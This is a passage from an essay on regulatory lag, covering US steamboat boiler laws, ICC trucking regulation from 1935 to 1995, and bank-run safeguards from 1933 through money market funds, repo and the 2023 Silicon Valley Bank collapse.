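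The 1852 Act came 36 years after the explosion of the steamboat Washington. The noticing stage lasted about eight years and the deciding stage lasted the other 28, because the 1838 Act was too weak to end the lag. Putting the new law into effect on the western rivers took only four months.

### Did the laws make travel safer?

The standard account comes from the historian John G. Burke, who argued in 1966 that mounting deaths discredited the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. On this view, increasingly enlightened federal rules corrected the failures of an unregulated system. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, likewise credits the two acts with a sharp fall in explosions.

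Langlois and colleagues divided the number of explosions each year by the distance that passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers. They used a list of explosions that Denault had corrected from ship directories. The table gives some of their results, with the number of explosions calculated from their rates.

| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
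|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 4 | 0.0795 | 0.596 |
| 1831 | 179 | 2 | 0.0112 | 0.067 |
| 1838 | 594 | 14 | 0.0236 | 0.475 |
| 1839 | 706 | 7 | 0.0099 | 0.105 |
| 1852 | 2,036 | 16 | 0.0079 | 0.117 |
| 1853 | 2,295 | 5 | 0.0022 | 0.004 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 6 | 0.0022 | 0.040 |

Between 1825 and 1852 the number of steamboat explosions rose fourfold, but travel rose fortyfold. Newspapers therefore had more disasters to report even though the risk of an explosion per mile had fallen sharply. By 1852 explosions killed fewer people per mile than American cars did in the 1920s, although the car figures count vehicle-miles and the steamboat figures leave out fires, collisions and sunken trees.

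To separate the laws from this general improvement, Langlois and colleagues estimated an equation of the form

$$\ln r_t = a + bt + c\ln A_t + d\ln L_t + gR_t$$

where $r_t$ is the explosion rate in year $t$, $A_t$ the average age of the boats and $L_t$ a measure of how crowded they were. $R_t$ is 1 from 1853 onwards and 0 before. They estimated $g$ at −1.049. Since $\exp(-1.049)$ is about 0.35, explosions after the 1852 Act ran about 65 per cent below the level that the other factors predicted. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they moved the starting date back to 1850 or 1848, so the break does seem to belong to 1852 or soon after. When they tried a similar term for the 1838 Act, it was never significant.

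They also projected the 1825–51 pattern forward. Actual explosions were about 77 per cent below the projection in 1853 and 42 per cent below it in 1860. Multiplying the projected rates by each year's traffic gives about 130 explosions over the eight years, compared with the 47 that occurred.

The gap narrowed because the projected rate fell by 61 per cent in seven years, while the actual rate was about the same in 1860 as in 1853. Such a rapid fall without the Act seems optimistic, since the rate was no lower in 1850 than in 1840. But safer equipment came into widespread use just before 1852, including better water gauges and "doctor pumps", which kept feeding the boilers while a boat was stopped. Some of the drop after 1852 may be due to this equipment.

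The evidence about the 1838 Act is weaker. Langlois and colleagues describe safety as improving steadily from the beginning, but their yearly figures show sudden changes. The explosion rate averaged 0.0227 in 1833–38, twice its level in 1831, and then 0.0100 in 1839–44, so one of the largest improvements came straight after the Act. They report finding no effect from the Act but do not print the regression. They may still be right that it had none, because the inspections were so poor and the Moselle disaster could have frightened crews into taking more care. But the figures do not rule out some benefit.

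Steamboat travel had become far safer per mile before Congress passed an effective law, so John Burke's picture of a failed system needs correcting. That does not make the law unnecessary, since sixteen boilers exploded on the western rivers in 1852 and the improvement that followed was large and fast. Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the pressure tests, while Mashaw gives it to the permanent inspectors and their power to make rules. The tests and the permanent inspectors were introduced at the same time, so the yearly totals don't show which mattered more.

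Langlois and colleagues also suggest that federal research may have improved safety more than federal regulation did. Few people on the rivers knew of the Franklin Institute's report, which had a separate printing of only 500 copies. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of Edmund Burke's report, which quoted the Institute's report at length. But the equation includes no measure of research, and the test with a starting date of 1850, soon after that printing, showed no significant drop. Knowledge may have spread too gradually for such a test to detect.

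Some engineers did not want to learn about explosions. According to a captain quoted in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008), the engineer of the Knoxville was offered a pamphlet on the subject the day the boat exploded at New Orleans in December 1850, and turned it down, saying he understood his business. Research probably helped most by giving Congress sensible rules to enact in 1852, which inspectors could then enforce on people who had never read the research.

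### The Evans safety guard

Officials also used the new law to promote a doubtful device. Congress had required high-pressure boilers to carry a metal alloy that would melt at a set temperature and let steam escape. The Treasury favoured Cadwallader Evans's safety guard, which used such an alloy to warn the engineer of danger. The guard had scientific support because Bache had worked on a similar idea. But chemists were still trying to make an alloy that melted at the right temperature, and Bernhardt concludes that the guard apparently did not work well. The Treasury had nevertheless installed it on hundreds of boats by 1855.

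Treasury officials wanted a device that worked by itself because they did not trust engineers to be competent or careful. The engineers called the guard "humbug" and resented losing control of their machinery. They had an obvious interest in dismissing it, and the captain who described the Knoxville explosion wanted Congress to make it compulsory. Yet the engineers seem to have been right about the guard, and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s.

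The supervising inspectors were more careful with other inventions. When the Treasury secretary asked them to report on a safety guard by an inventor named Reeder, which they had already rejected twice, they explained that it would not work as claimed. They added that approving one device did not exclude others that performed as well. A pressure test also leaves the choice of design open, because a boiler of any design can pass it. But Congress wrote the alloy into the Act, which committed boat owners to one method before anyone had made it reliable.

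### The board's own lag

The supervising inspectors moved quickly when they could act alone. The Senate confirmed seven of the nine within a week of the Act. They first met on 27 October 1852 and by 2 November had adopted the necessary forms and their first rules for inspections and pilots. One rule required boats in fog to sound bells and whistles at least every two minutes. By March 1853 inspectors in Cincinnati had suspended pilots who failed to sound these signals before a collision, but only briefly because the rule was new.

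Congress had exempted ferries, tugs and small canal steamers from the Act. These boats remained under the 1838 Act, so Congress had layered the new system on top of one widely known to be defective. In a letter in Scientific American, *The New Steamboat Law* (1853), an engineer who had worked for the bill wrote that opposition from "Mr. Vanderbilt and others" had been so strong that its sponsors accepted the exemptions rather than risk getting no law. He also complained that the government had already replaced capable supervising inspectors with party appointees who knew nothing about steamboats.

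In its first annual report, in 1853, the board asked Congress to cover the exempt boats, which it suspected of causing collisions with passenger steamers, and to require all vessels to carry lights. In 1856 it drafted a revision of the Act in 28 sections and spent most of a special meeting in Washington lobbying for it. By 1860 Congress had enacted none of the board's proposals. The House passed some of them that year, but the Senate did not take them up. Mashaw thinks the approaching civil war probably distracted Congress. The board could still revise its own rules, and in 1857 it rewrote those for pilots and ordered 4,000 copies. But it could not make the ferries and tugs on the same rivers follow them.

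## Railway regulation applied to trucks, 1887–1995

In 1935 the US Congress placed interstate trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission, an agency it had created in 1887 to regulate railways. Unlike the steamboat inspectors, who had lacked authority over ferries and tugs, the commission had authority over trucks. But its methods suited railways, and it kept applying them to trucks for about forty years.

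### What the commission was for

A railway has to buy land and lay track before it can carry anything, and after that an extra wagonload costs it very little. Where two railways connected the same cities, each had a reason to cut its rates almost to that small extra cost. They made up the money in towns with only one line, so a farmer there could pay more for a short journey than a city merchant paid for a longer one on the same track. Some states passed laws against this, but in 1886 the Supreme Court held in the Wabash case that they could not regulate journeys across state lines. Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. (JURIST's *Origin of Transportation Industry Regulation* calls railways the first industry to come under federal regulation, which overlooks steamboats.)

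The Act required rates to be "reasonable and just". Railways had to publish them, and could not normally charge more for a shorter haul than for a longer one over the same line. But the commission had no power to set rates. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let it set maximum rates and inspect the railways' accounts, and made its orders binding unless a court stopped them. In 1920 Congress also gave it control of minimum rates, and required railways to obtain a "certificate of public convenience and necessity", an official finding that the public needed the service, before building a new line. This was a reasonable precaution for railways, since building a second line beside an existing one could waste a great deal of money.

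### Why Congress put trucks under it

Trucks were cheap and ran on public roads. Americans had registered a million of them by 1920 and 3.7 million by 1929, according to Ernst's *Motor Carrier Regulation and the Law, 1920-1955* (2019). In the Senate Committee on Commerce's *The Motor Carrier Act of 1935* (1965), a collection of participants' memories, a former commission lawyer recalled that New England had about 100 trucking firms serving the general public for every railway. Regulators therefore had few monopolies to restrain in trucking. In Ernst's account, truck regulation served mainly to limit competition, rather than to share out fixed costs fairly among customers as railway regulation mainly did.

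Most states already licensed truckers through the commissions that regulated railways and electricity. According to Moore's *Unfinished Business in Motor Carrier Deregulation* (1991), California began only after railways sued its commission to force it to. In 1925 the Supreme Court ended most state control of trucks that crossed state lines. Congress held its first hearings on a federal replacement in 1926, and the deciding stage lasted nine years, until 1935.

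State commissioners drafted the leading bill with help from railway executives and a trucking group. Joseph Eastman, a member of the Interstate Commerce Commission whom President Roosevelt had made Federal Coordinator of Transportation, wrote the version that passed. His staff was also required to consider relaxing the rules on railways instead. Some large truckers supported him, including John Keeshin, who toured the country arguing for federal control of "chiselers" and "gypsy operators" who hauled goods for whatever they could get.

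The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main body, at first opposed commission control. It preferred the code of conduct that truckers had agreed to under the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law that let industries restrict their own competition. Many truckers also feared that the commission would be "railroad minded". Moore reports that the association changed its position after the Supreme Court struck down the act in 1935. It also won a promise that a separate Bureau of Motor Carriers would handle trucking, but Ernst notes that the bureau's director was a railway regulator and that the commission still issued all the orders.

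The Motor Carrier Act of August 1935 added rules for trucks to the existing railway law. Common carriers, which served the general public, now needed a certificate, and contract carriers, which worked for a few regular customers, needed a permit. Common carriers had to file their rates thirty days in advance, and the commission could reject rates it considered too low. The Act also covered safety and drivers' hours. Companies carrying their own goods and truckers carrying unprocessed farm products needed no certificate. Congress made the second exemption to help farmers.

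### Certificates, detours and empty trucks

Existing truckers could continue under a "grandfather" clause if they proved what they had been doing. Moore reports that some 89,000 applied and that the commission granted fewer than a third of the applications and placed considerable limits on those it granted. Nelson (1965) explains in *The Effects of Entry Control in Surface Transport* that applicants had to show they had carried each kind of goods regularly, in substantial amounts, and without a break until the commission decided the case. Most decisions came in 1941 or later, so a firm whose customers had changed in the meantime could lose the right to serve its old trade.

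A new trucking company generally had to show that existing truckers could not physically handle the traffic. The commission ruled early on that an offer of lower rates did not count as grounds for entry, even though lower rates are the most obvious reason to want another competitor.

In 1941 a federal Board of Investigation and Research took a 10 per cent random sample of regulated intercity truckers and found that 62 per cent were allowed to carry only particular goods. Of these, excluding firms with specialised equipment, about 40 per cent were limited to one commodity or class of commodities. About a third of all the truckers faced limits on what they could carry on return trips, and almost a tenth could carry nothing back.

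Certificates also specified routes. If a firm with the right to drive from A to B bought another firm's right to drive from B to C, it had to take goods from A to C through B, however far out of the way. Nelson cites Pacific Eastern Refrigerated Lines, which drove between 35 and 470 extra miles on each trip from the Midwest to the West Coast because its certificate required it to pass through Rapid City, South Dakota. The Maryland Transportation Company asked to skip a similar detour through Frederick, which added 53.4 miles and $29.93 to each one-way trip. The commission refused in 1959, although the company had moved 732 truckloads in about six months. If all of them took the detour, it added about 39,000 miles and $22,000 in total.

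Even small changes required a formal case. Bee Line Express, which served small towns in Alabama, spent about $1,500 applying to serve two more. The commission let it serve Albertville, with 5,037 people, but not Boaz, with 3,078.

Publishing rates at first made them fall, because truckers could see what their rivals charged and undercut it. One Philadelphia firm that had never carried cigars filed a lower cigar rate in the hope of winning some of that business. The commission responded by setting minimum rates. Truckers also formed rate bureaus, committees in which competing firms agreed on what to charge, and in 1948 Congress exempted these from antitrust law over President Truman's veto. Firms could still propose lower rates, but protests against rate cuts rose from 227 in 1946 to 4,712 in 1962, by Nelson's count. In a sample of formal decisions from 1955, the commission disapproved 71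 per cent of the rate cuts it had suspended.

### Who paid and who gained

The farm exemption created something close to an experiment. In the 1950s the courts decided that dressed poultry and frozen fruit and vegetables were farm products, which freed truckers to carry them at any price. The Department of Agriculture found that rates for fresh poultry in 1956–57 were about 33 per cent below those of 1952, and rates for frozen poultry 36 per cent below those of 1955. Rates for frozen fruit and vegetables fell by 11 to 29 per cent. In August 1958 frozen fruit and vegetables came back under regulation, and their rates mostly rose. That reversal makes it hard to attribute the earlier fall to a general decline in trucking costs, though Nelson suspects that lower pay for drivers explains part of the fall.

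The law limited what exempt truckers could carry on the return trip, so they often drove home empty. In a Highway Research Board study of 23,610 loads, 5 per cent of their loads belonged to trips that were full in both directions, against 52 per cent for common carriers, which the certificates protected. Supporters of the certificates could cite this gap in their defence, but when the two groups ran similar shares of their miles loaded, exempt truckers' costs on the road were about 10 per cent lower.

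To estimate who had received the extra money, the economist Nancy Rose measured how trucking firms' share prices responded to announcements about deregulation. Rose (1985), in *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry*, found that expected profits fell by 8 to 19 per cent of the firms' value, whereas the announcements should have done shareholders little harm if high rates had merely covered high costs. Rose (1988), in *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation*, puts the loss for 32 firms at more than $872 million in 1986 dollars. The average price of certificates in samples that Moore collected also fell, from $500,000 in the mid-1970s to $15,000 in 1982.

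Drivers in the Teamsters union lost more than shareholders did. *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation* (Rose, 1987) compared wages before and after the reforms. Union drivers had earned 50 per cent more than non-union drivers, and afterwards earned less than 30 per cent more, which cost them between $950 million and $1.6 billion a year. Rose found no sign that non-union drivers had shared in the gains from regulation. Shareholders suffered a one-time fall in capital value, equivalent to about $87 million a year at a 10 per cent return. Union drivers therefore seem to have received a much larger share of the gains than shareholders, even allowing for trucking firms outside the sample. *What Are Over-the-Road Truckers Paid For?* (2012) reports earnings patterns that contradict Rose's predictions and attributes part of drivers' pay to how firms organise the work.

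The number of regulated trucking firms had fallen from about 26,000 in 1939 to 16,000 in 1975, while traffic grew several times over. By 1985 there were more than 33,000. What happened to rates is less clear than the usual summary, that they fell sharply after deregulation. Rose's 1988 figures for the larger firms allow a comparison with the years before it:

| Revenue per ton-mile, in 1986 cents | 1970 | 1978 | 1984 | Yearly change, 1970–78 | Yearly change, 1978–84 |
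|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common carriers | 20.34 | 16.76 | 14.46 | −2.4% | −2.4% |
| Contract carriers | 18.70 | 16.65 | 12.26 | −1.4% | −5.0% |

Common carriers' rates fell no faster after 1978 than before. Only the rates of contract carriers, who haul full truckloads, fell faster, and most newcomers entered the full-truckload business. Longer hauls also lower revenue per ton-mile, and the recessions of the early 1980s would have pushed rates down anyway. Better evidence comes from Florida, which stopped regulating trucking within the state in 1980. Blair, Kaserman and McClave examined ten firms' rates there and found that they fell 15 per cent, after allowing for fuel prices and the type of shipment.

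Opponents had predicted that small towns would lose service and that accidents would rise. The studies Rose reviewed found no decline in service to small towns. Accidents per truck mile continued to fall, but Rose thought the evidence on safety too sparse to settle the matter.

### Capture, or a familiar model?

Many economists explain this history as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. George Stigler gave the theory its best-known form in 1971, arguing that industries generally seek regulation for their own benefit. The rival explanation is that officials sincerely thought competition was ruining trucking and applied the model they knew, railway regulation. The EU later also used a familiar model when it based its AI rules on product-safety law.

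Sincere concern about the industry explains much of what happened in 1935. Trucking was in distress, and drivers in one government survey averaged $24.04 a week in July 1933. *Motor Carrier Act (1935)*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes the Supreme Court's later description of the industry as "unstable economically", and the Federal Bar Association (2015) writes of "a clear need for legislation". But poor earnings in a depression do not show that an industry has too many firms. Most of the favorable recollections that the Senate published in 1965 came from people who had run the system or made a living under it. The main trucking association did not want the commission to regulate trucking, but the code it preferred also restricted competition, so truckers and officials disagreed mostly about who should impose the restrictions.

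Railways had pressed for the law, and the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1952 that the commission was coming to serve their interests. Its decisions on trucks fit that argument poorly. The commission refused to treat existing rail service as sufficient reason to keep a trucker out. Trucks' share of freight between cities rose from about 9 per cent in 1932 to 24 per cent in 1963, while the railways' share fell from 74 to 43 per cent.

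Capture by established truckers explains the commission's strictness much better than an honest mistake does. Nelson points out that the commission applied nearly the same statutory tests far more generously to shipping firms, so the Act's wording did not force it to be strict with trucks. When senators asked in 1955 how its restrictions affected efficiency and rates, the commission replied that it had "no figures available", and four years later it still had no such analysis. Overwork may be part of the reason, since trucking took up more than 40 per cent of its time, but an agency that had made an honest mistake would have had good reason to study those effects.

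Eastman and his colleagues probably extended the railway model in good faith, with the railways urging them on. The certificates then gave truckers and drivers a great deal to lose, which is a political form of increasing returns. Neither explanation predicts that the commission itself would start dismantling the rules.

### How the rules ended

President Kennedy asked Congress to cut back freight regulation in 1962, but the Johnson administration opposed the resulting bill and it failed. In 1971 the Nixon White House declined to push a similar plan because the Teamsters, one of the few unions friendly to Republicans, were against it. President Ford proposed a bill in November 1975, but Congress did not consider it.

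New appointments to the commission loosened trucking regulation after bills to do so had failed. Ford chose several commissioners who favoured competition, and President Carter chose more. In June 1975 the commission had already barred rate bureaus from protesting when a member set its own rate. It then enlarged the zones around big cities in which trucks needed no federal certificate, and issued further rules in 1978 and 1979. It needed no new law because the 1935 Act was so vague. According to Ernst, Eastman had acknowledged that probably no court could overturn an order for conflicting with the Act's statement of policy. The new commissioners could admit newcomers under the same "public convenience and necessity" standard that their predecessors had used to exclude them.

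The common carriers and the Teamsters fought reform with lawsuits and lobbying. The American Trucking Associations was divided, because contract carriers and companies that carried their own goods wanted the restrictions lifted. Independent drivers, consumer groups, small businesses and large customers such as Sears and DuPont also supported reform. Congress had already deregulated airlines in 1978. Fuel was expensive, and Carter, in *Trucking Industry Deregulation Legislation Statement on Action by the Senate Commerce Committee*, promised to save hundreds of millions of gallons by ending outdated limits on routes and return loads.

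The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 reversed the burden of proof, so that objectors had to show that a new service would harm the public, not just that existing truckers would lose revenue. According to Rose, the Act wrote most of the commission's reforms into law but somewhat limited how much further the commission could go. That probably helps explain why it passed. Defenders of the old rules had been able to block bills for nearly two decades, but by 1980 blocking a bill would have left them facing a commission that was already letting their competitors in.

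The railways themselves wanted change. Their return on shareholders' equity had averaged 2.2 per cent in 1970–75, and the commission made it hard for them to close lines or merge. Rail unions opposed deregulation, as did electricity companies that feared paying more to move coal. But Congress was covering the losses of two railways, Amtrak and Conrail, and wanted to spend less. The Staggers Rail Act of October 1980 freed most rates from regulation. It kept regulation roughly where the problem of 1887 still existed, among customers who had only one railway and no good alternative. The commission could review these customers' rates if they were above 180 per cent of variable cost.

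Truckers still had to file their rates. They filed 1.2 million in the 1987 fiscal year, and Moore says people generally ignored these rates. In 1994 Congress ended most of this filing and overrode the states' remaining controls on truckers' rates and routes. The House first voted 417 to 8 to abolish the commission, and Congress did so at the end of 1995, 33 years after Kennedy's message to Congress. A new Surface Transportation Board took over the remaining railway work.

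## Bank safeguards built for deposits, from 1933 to Silicon Valley Bank

The safeguards that Congress built for deposits in 1933 largely ended runs on American banks for decades. But from the 1970s, savers and large investors put trillions of dollars into accounts that worked much like deposits but lay outside the regulatory perimeter, the legal line between the activities a regulator covers and those it does not. These accounts had runs in 2008 and again in 2020. In 2023, a run also destroyed Silicon Valley Bank, a large bank inside the perimeter, in two days.

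### Bank runs and the law of 1933

A bank promises to repay deposits on demand but lends most of the money out for years. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 and has $10 in cash and $100 in sound loans. It can repay everyone if it waits for the borrowers to pay. If it has to sell the loans quickly and gets only $70 for them, it has $80 in all, and the depositors owed the last $20 get nothing. Anyone who expects the others to withdraw therefore has reason to withdraw first, even if the bank was sound before the withdrawals began.

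Nearly 10,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Century of Change*. Congress responded in June 1933 with the Banking Act, usually called the Glass-Steagall Act. It created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors up to a limit if their bank fails. Depositors with less than the limit therefore have no reason to join a bank run. The limit was $2,500 in January 1934, doubled that July, and is now $250,000.

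Maues explains in *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)* that deposit insurance was the most disputed part of the law. Small rural banks wanted insurance, large banks expected to end up paying for it, and President Roosevelt threatened a veto. Several states had already tried insuring deposits, without success.

The Act also banned interest on checking accounts and let the Federal Reserve, the central bank, cap the interest on other deposits. These rules became known as Regulation Q. Congress believed that banks competing for deposits had promised too much interest and then made risky loans to earn it. Later research, starting with the economist George Benston's in 1964, found little evidence of this. The Act also separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which issue and trade securities. Firms had a year to choose between the two businesses. Hardly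 anyone objected to the separation at the time, but it later became by far the most disputed part of the law.

Gorton and Metrick (2010), in *Regulating the Shadow Banking System*, credit Depression-era rules with about 75 years free of financial panics, longer than any earlier such period in American history. They attribute this to "some combination of luck and genius".

### Money market funds

Regulation Q's ceilings on deposit interest did little harm while market rates were low, but inflation then pushed market rates far above them. From July 1979 a bank could pay at most 5.25 per cent on an ordinary savings account, while three-month Treasury bills yielded about 10 per cent on average that year. Wealthy savers could buy the bills themselves, but small savers could not, because the Treasury had required a minimum purchase of $10,000 since 1970.

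In 1971 Bruce Bent and Henry Brown founded the Reserve Fund, the first money market fund. It pooled small sums, bought short-term debt and passed on the interest. Legally its customers owned shares in an investment company, so Regulation Q did not apply. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), not a bank regulator, oversaw the fund. Money funds later kept their share price at $1 by rounding to the nearest cent. A customer could put in $500 and take out $500 on demand, so the shares felt like a deposit, but they were not insured.

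| Date | Assets of American money market funds |
|---|---|
| Late 1970s | about $4 billion |
| 1980 | $76.4 billion |
| 2000 | $1.8 trillion |
| 2008 (peak) | $3.8 trillion |

These figures come from Gorton and Metrick, who call the funds a response to Regulation Q. The timing supports that explanation, since the funds grew about nineteenfold in roughly three years while the ceilings held down bank rates. Congress began phasing out the ceilings in 1980, and in 1982 it let banks offer a competing account with no ceiling, which drew $300 billion in three months. The money funds shrank by about a fifth during 1983. For small savers, the lag lasted about eleven years.

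Yet the funds soon grew again, which the ceilings cannot explain. Gorton and Metrick point to another advantage, that the funds offered an implied guarantee without paying for it. The funds kept the $1 price so reliably that investors treated it as guaranteed, while banks paid for deposit insurance and passed the cost on to depositors.

### Securitisation and repo

Banks also moved loans off their own books through securitisation. A bank sells a pool of loans to a special-purpose vehicle, a legal shell with no staff or premises. The shell funds the purchase by selling bonds, which it repays from the borrowers' instalments. It ranks the bonds so that some investors are paid before others and take less risk.

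Regulation gave banks a reason to do this. In 1981 American regulators announced explicit capital requirements for the first time, and banks had until June 1985 to fund at least 5.5 per cent of their assets with capital, which is mainly shareholders' money. A bank needed $5.50 of capital to keep $100 of loans, but could avoid that requirement by selling the loans to a shell. Gorton and Metrick report that for every dollar of loans funded on lenders' books, the amount funded off their books rose from nothing in 1980 to more than 60 cents in 2007.

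Before 2008, deposit insurance covered only $100,000 per account, which made it almost useless to a pension fund with $100 million to deposit for a week. Gary Gorton told the Minneapolis Fed (2010) that such institutions basically needed a checking account. Many of them used repo, short for "sale and repurchase agreement", in which an investment bank sells a bond to the investor and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The investor has in effect made a deposit, with the bond as security.

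In Gorton and Metrick's example of a repo, a bank sells an investor a bond worth $100 for $80 and agrees to buy it back for $88. The extra $8 is 10 per cent interest on the $80. The $20 gap between the bond's value and the loan is called the haircut, and it protects the investor if the bond falls in price. If the bank fails, the investor keeps the bond. Since 1984 American bankruptcy law has let repo investors sell certain kinds of collateral immediately instead of waiting with other creditors, and in 2005 Congress extended this to any stock or bond.

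Nobody knows how large the repo market became, because there were no complete official statistics. The 18 dealers that reported to the Federal Reserve were financing $4.5 trillion of securities through repo in March 2008. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements put the whole American market at over $10 trillion, an estimate that counts some transactions twice. Economists call this kind of bank-like lending without a bank's public backing "shadow banking". As it grew, the safeguards of 1933 covered a shrinking share of what people used as deposits.

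### A run without queues

| | Run on deposits | Run on repo |
|---|---|---|
| What the lender holds | A claim on the bank, payable on demand | A loan due very soon, secured by bonds |
| What protects the lender | Insurance, up to a limit | The bonds, plus the haircut |
| What starts the run | Doubts about the bank | Doubts about the bank and about what its bonds would fetch |
| How lenders withdraw | They take their money out | They demand a larger haircut or refuse to renew |
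| What the bank has to do | Sell loans quickly | Sell bonds quickly |

The fourth row is the least obvious. If a bank has borrowed the full $100 against a bond and lenders start to insist on a 20 per cent haircut, it must find $20 elsewhere, exactly as if someone had withdrawn $20. A bank's own money has to cover the haircut on every bond it finances this way. With own funds $E$ and a haircut $h$, the most it can hold is

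$$A_{\max} = \frac{E}{h}$$

A bank with $5 of its own can hold $100 of bonds when the haircut is 5 per cent. At 20 per cent it can hold only $25 and has to sell the other $75. If prices fall by 2 per cent before it has sold any, it loses $2 of its $5 and can hold only $15. Other banks own similar bonds, so these sales make those banks' lenders nervous too.

Gorton and Metrick argue that this happened in 2007 and 2008. Losses on mortgages to risky borrowers made people doubt bonds they had bought because they did not need to examine them. Checking thousands of loans was expensive, so lenders backed away from securitised bonds in general. In a published comment, Andrei Shleifer summarises their paper as claiming that the withdrawal of repo, or the sharp rise in its cost, was primarily responsible for the crisis.

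That is probably too strong. Arvind Krishnamurthy, Stefan Nagel and Dmitry Orlov later found that repo lending by money funds and securities lenders had financed few private mortgage bonds and similar assets. Asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that bank-sponsored vehicles issued to hold such bonds, mattered more. Those vehicles had about $1.4 trillion of assets just before the crisis, and more than half of the paper they issued each day came due within four days. Repo between dealers and hedge funds may have shrunk much more, but the data are poor. There is strong evidence of a run on uninsured short-term debt, but weaker evidence that repo was the main part of it.

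### September 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September 2008. The Reserve Primary Fund, the original money fund of 1971, had about $62 billion in assets, of which $785 million was Lehman debt, so its loss was little more than 1 per cent. But investors knew that whoever left first would get a full dollar per share, and by Tuesday afternoon they had asked for about $40 billion. If the fund had paid them all, the people who stayed would have had less than 97 cents a share. On Tuesday the fund announced a price of 97 cents and soon stopped paying withdrawals.

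Investors then left other funds that held private companies' debt. Between September and December they withdrew a net $234 billion from these funds, while funds that mainly held Treasury debt took in $489 billion. The run threatened firms that had nothing to do with mortgages, because the funds losing investors bought much of the short-term debt that banks and large companies used to pay their bills. The Treasury took four days to announce, on 19 September, that it would guarantee money fund shares, which the government had left uninsured for 37 years. (Gorton and Metrick date the guarantee to 29 September, when the programme opened.) The Treasury never had to pay a claim.

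### Three reforms and a second rescue

In early 2010 the SEC made money funds hold more cash-like assets and shorter-term debt. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, hardly dealt with money funds, securitisation or repo. Gorton and Metrick supported a proposal from the Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers and officials. Under it, a fund that promised $1 a share would have to become a special kind of bank, with insurance and supervision, and any other fund would have to let its price move. They thought the idea had stalled partly because "a $4 trillion industry can make for a powerful lobby", and partly because 2010 was a dangerous time to disrupt the market. In 2012 the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, dropped a plan for further rules when three of the five commissioners would not support it.

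The SEC adopted part of the idea in 2014. From October 2016, funds that held private debt and served institutions had to let their share price move. They could also charge departing investors a fee, or block withdrawals for a time, if easily sold assets fell below 30 per cent of the total. More than $1 trillion moved from funds holding private debt to funds holding government debt, and that shift probably did more for safety than the rules.

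Investors ran on the remaining funds again in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Funds open to outside institutions lost about 30 per cent of their assets in two weeks, a larger share than in September 2008. The power to block withdrawals was meant to prevent runs, but investors left fastest from funds close to the 30 per cent line because they wanted to get out before those funds could use it. On 18 March the Federal Reserve announced that it would lend banks money to buy the funds' assets, and the withdrawals eased.

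In 2023 the SEC removed the power to block withdrawals in this way and required institutional funds holding private debt to charge a fee when more than 5 per cent of their money left in a day. The fee makes the people leaving bear the cost of the sales they cause, so it addresses the reason for runs more directly than a gate does, but it has not yet been tested in a crisis. The government's refusal to insure the funds has not become any more believable either, because Congress barred the Treasury in October 2008 from repeating its guarantee in the same way, then suspended the bar in March 2020.

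### Did the repeal of 1999 cause the crisis?

In 1999 the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act repealed the part of the 1933 separation that stopped commercial and investment banks from belonging to the same company. Critics blame the repeal for the 2008 financial crisis. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that it brought the investment banks' appetite for risk into commercial banking. Timothy Geithner, Treasury Secretary from 2009, thought that subprime mortgages, inflated credit ratings and uncontrolled securitisation mattered more.

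The firms that failed mostly support Geithner's view. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks with no large commercial bank attached, as the 1933 Act had intended. AIG was an insurer. Washington Mutual and Countrywide made mortgages, which the old law allowed. Money funds already held $1.8 trillion by 2000, and nothing in the 1933 separation would have stopped an investment bank from borrowing through repo. If anything, investment banks needed repo more because they could not take deposits.

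Citigroup is the strongest example for critics of the repeal. Citicorp merged in 1998 with Travelers, an insurer that owned an investment bank, and could keep the group together only if Congress changed the law. The group lost heavily on mortgage securities and needed $45 billion of government capital. But the Federal Reserve had been loosening the separation since 1987, so much of the mixing of businesses came before the repeal. The repeal also let commercial banks take over failing investment banks in 2008, as JPMorgan Chase did with Bear Stearns. Competition from large groups like Citigroup may have pushed the independent investment banks to take more risk, though nobody has shown how much. The repeal may have made the crisis somewhat worse, but restoring the separation would not have prevented it, because the run was on short-term debt that the 1933 Act had never covered.

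### Silicon Valley Bank and the speed of withdrawals

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was an ordinary deposit-taking bank under the usual supervision. Its customers were mainly technology and life-science companies and the venture capitalists who financed them. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, to $211 billion. At the end of 2022, about 94 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, against 41 per cent at comparable banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. The bank had put much of the money into long-dated government-backed bonds, which were very unlikely to default but lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

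On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Customers took this as a sign of distress and shared their concerns online and through their investors. On Thursday they withdrew $42 billion, a rate that the American Action Forum (2023), a think tank, puts at over $1 million a second. The bank told its supervisors to expect more than $100 billion of further withdrawals on Friday, and California's regulator closed it that morning.

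The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure supplies the figures for 2008 in this table:

| Bank | Withdrawals | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | $19 billion | 16 days | $1.2 billion |
| Wachovia, 2008 | about $10 billion | 8 days | $1.3 billion |
| SVB, 9 March 2023 | $42 billion | 1 day | $42 billion |
| SVB, expected on 10 March | over $100 billion | 1 day | over $100 billion |

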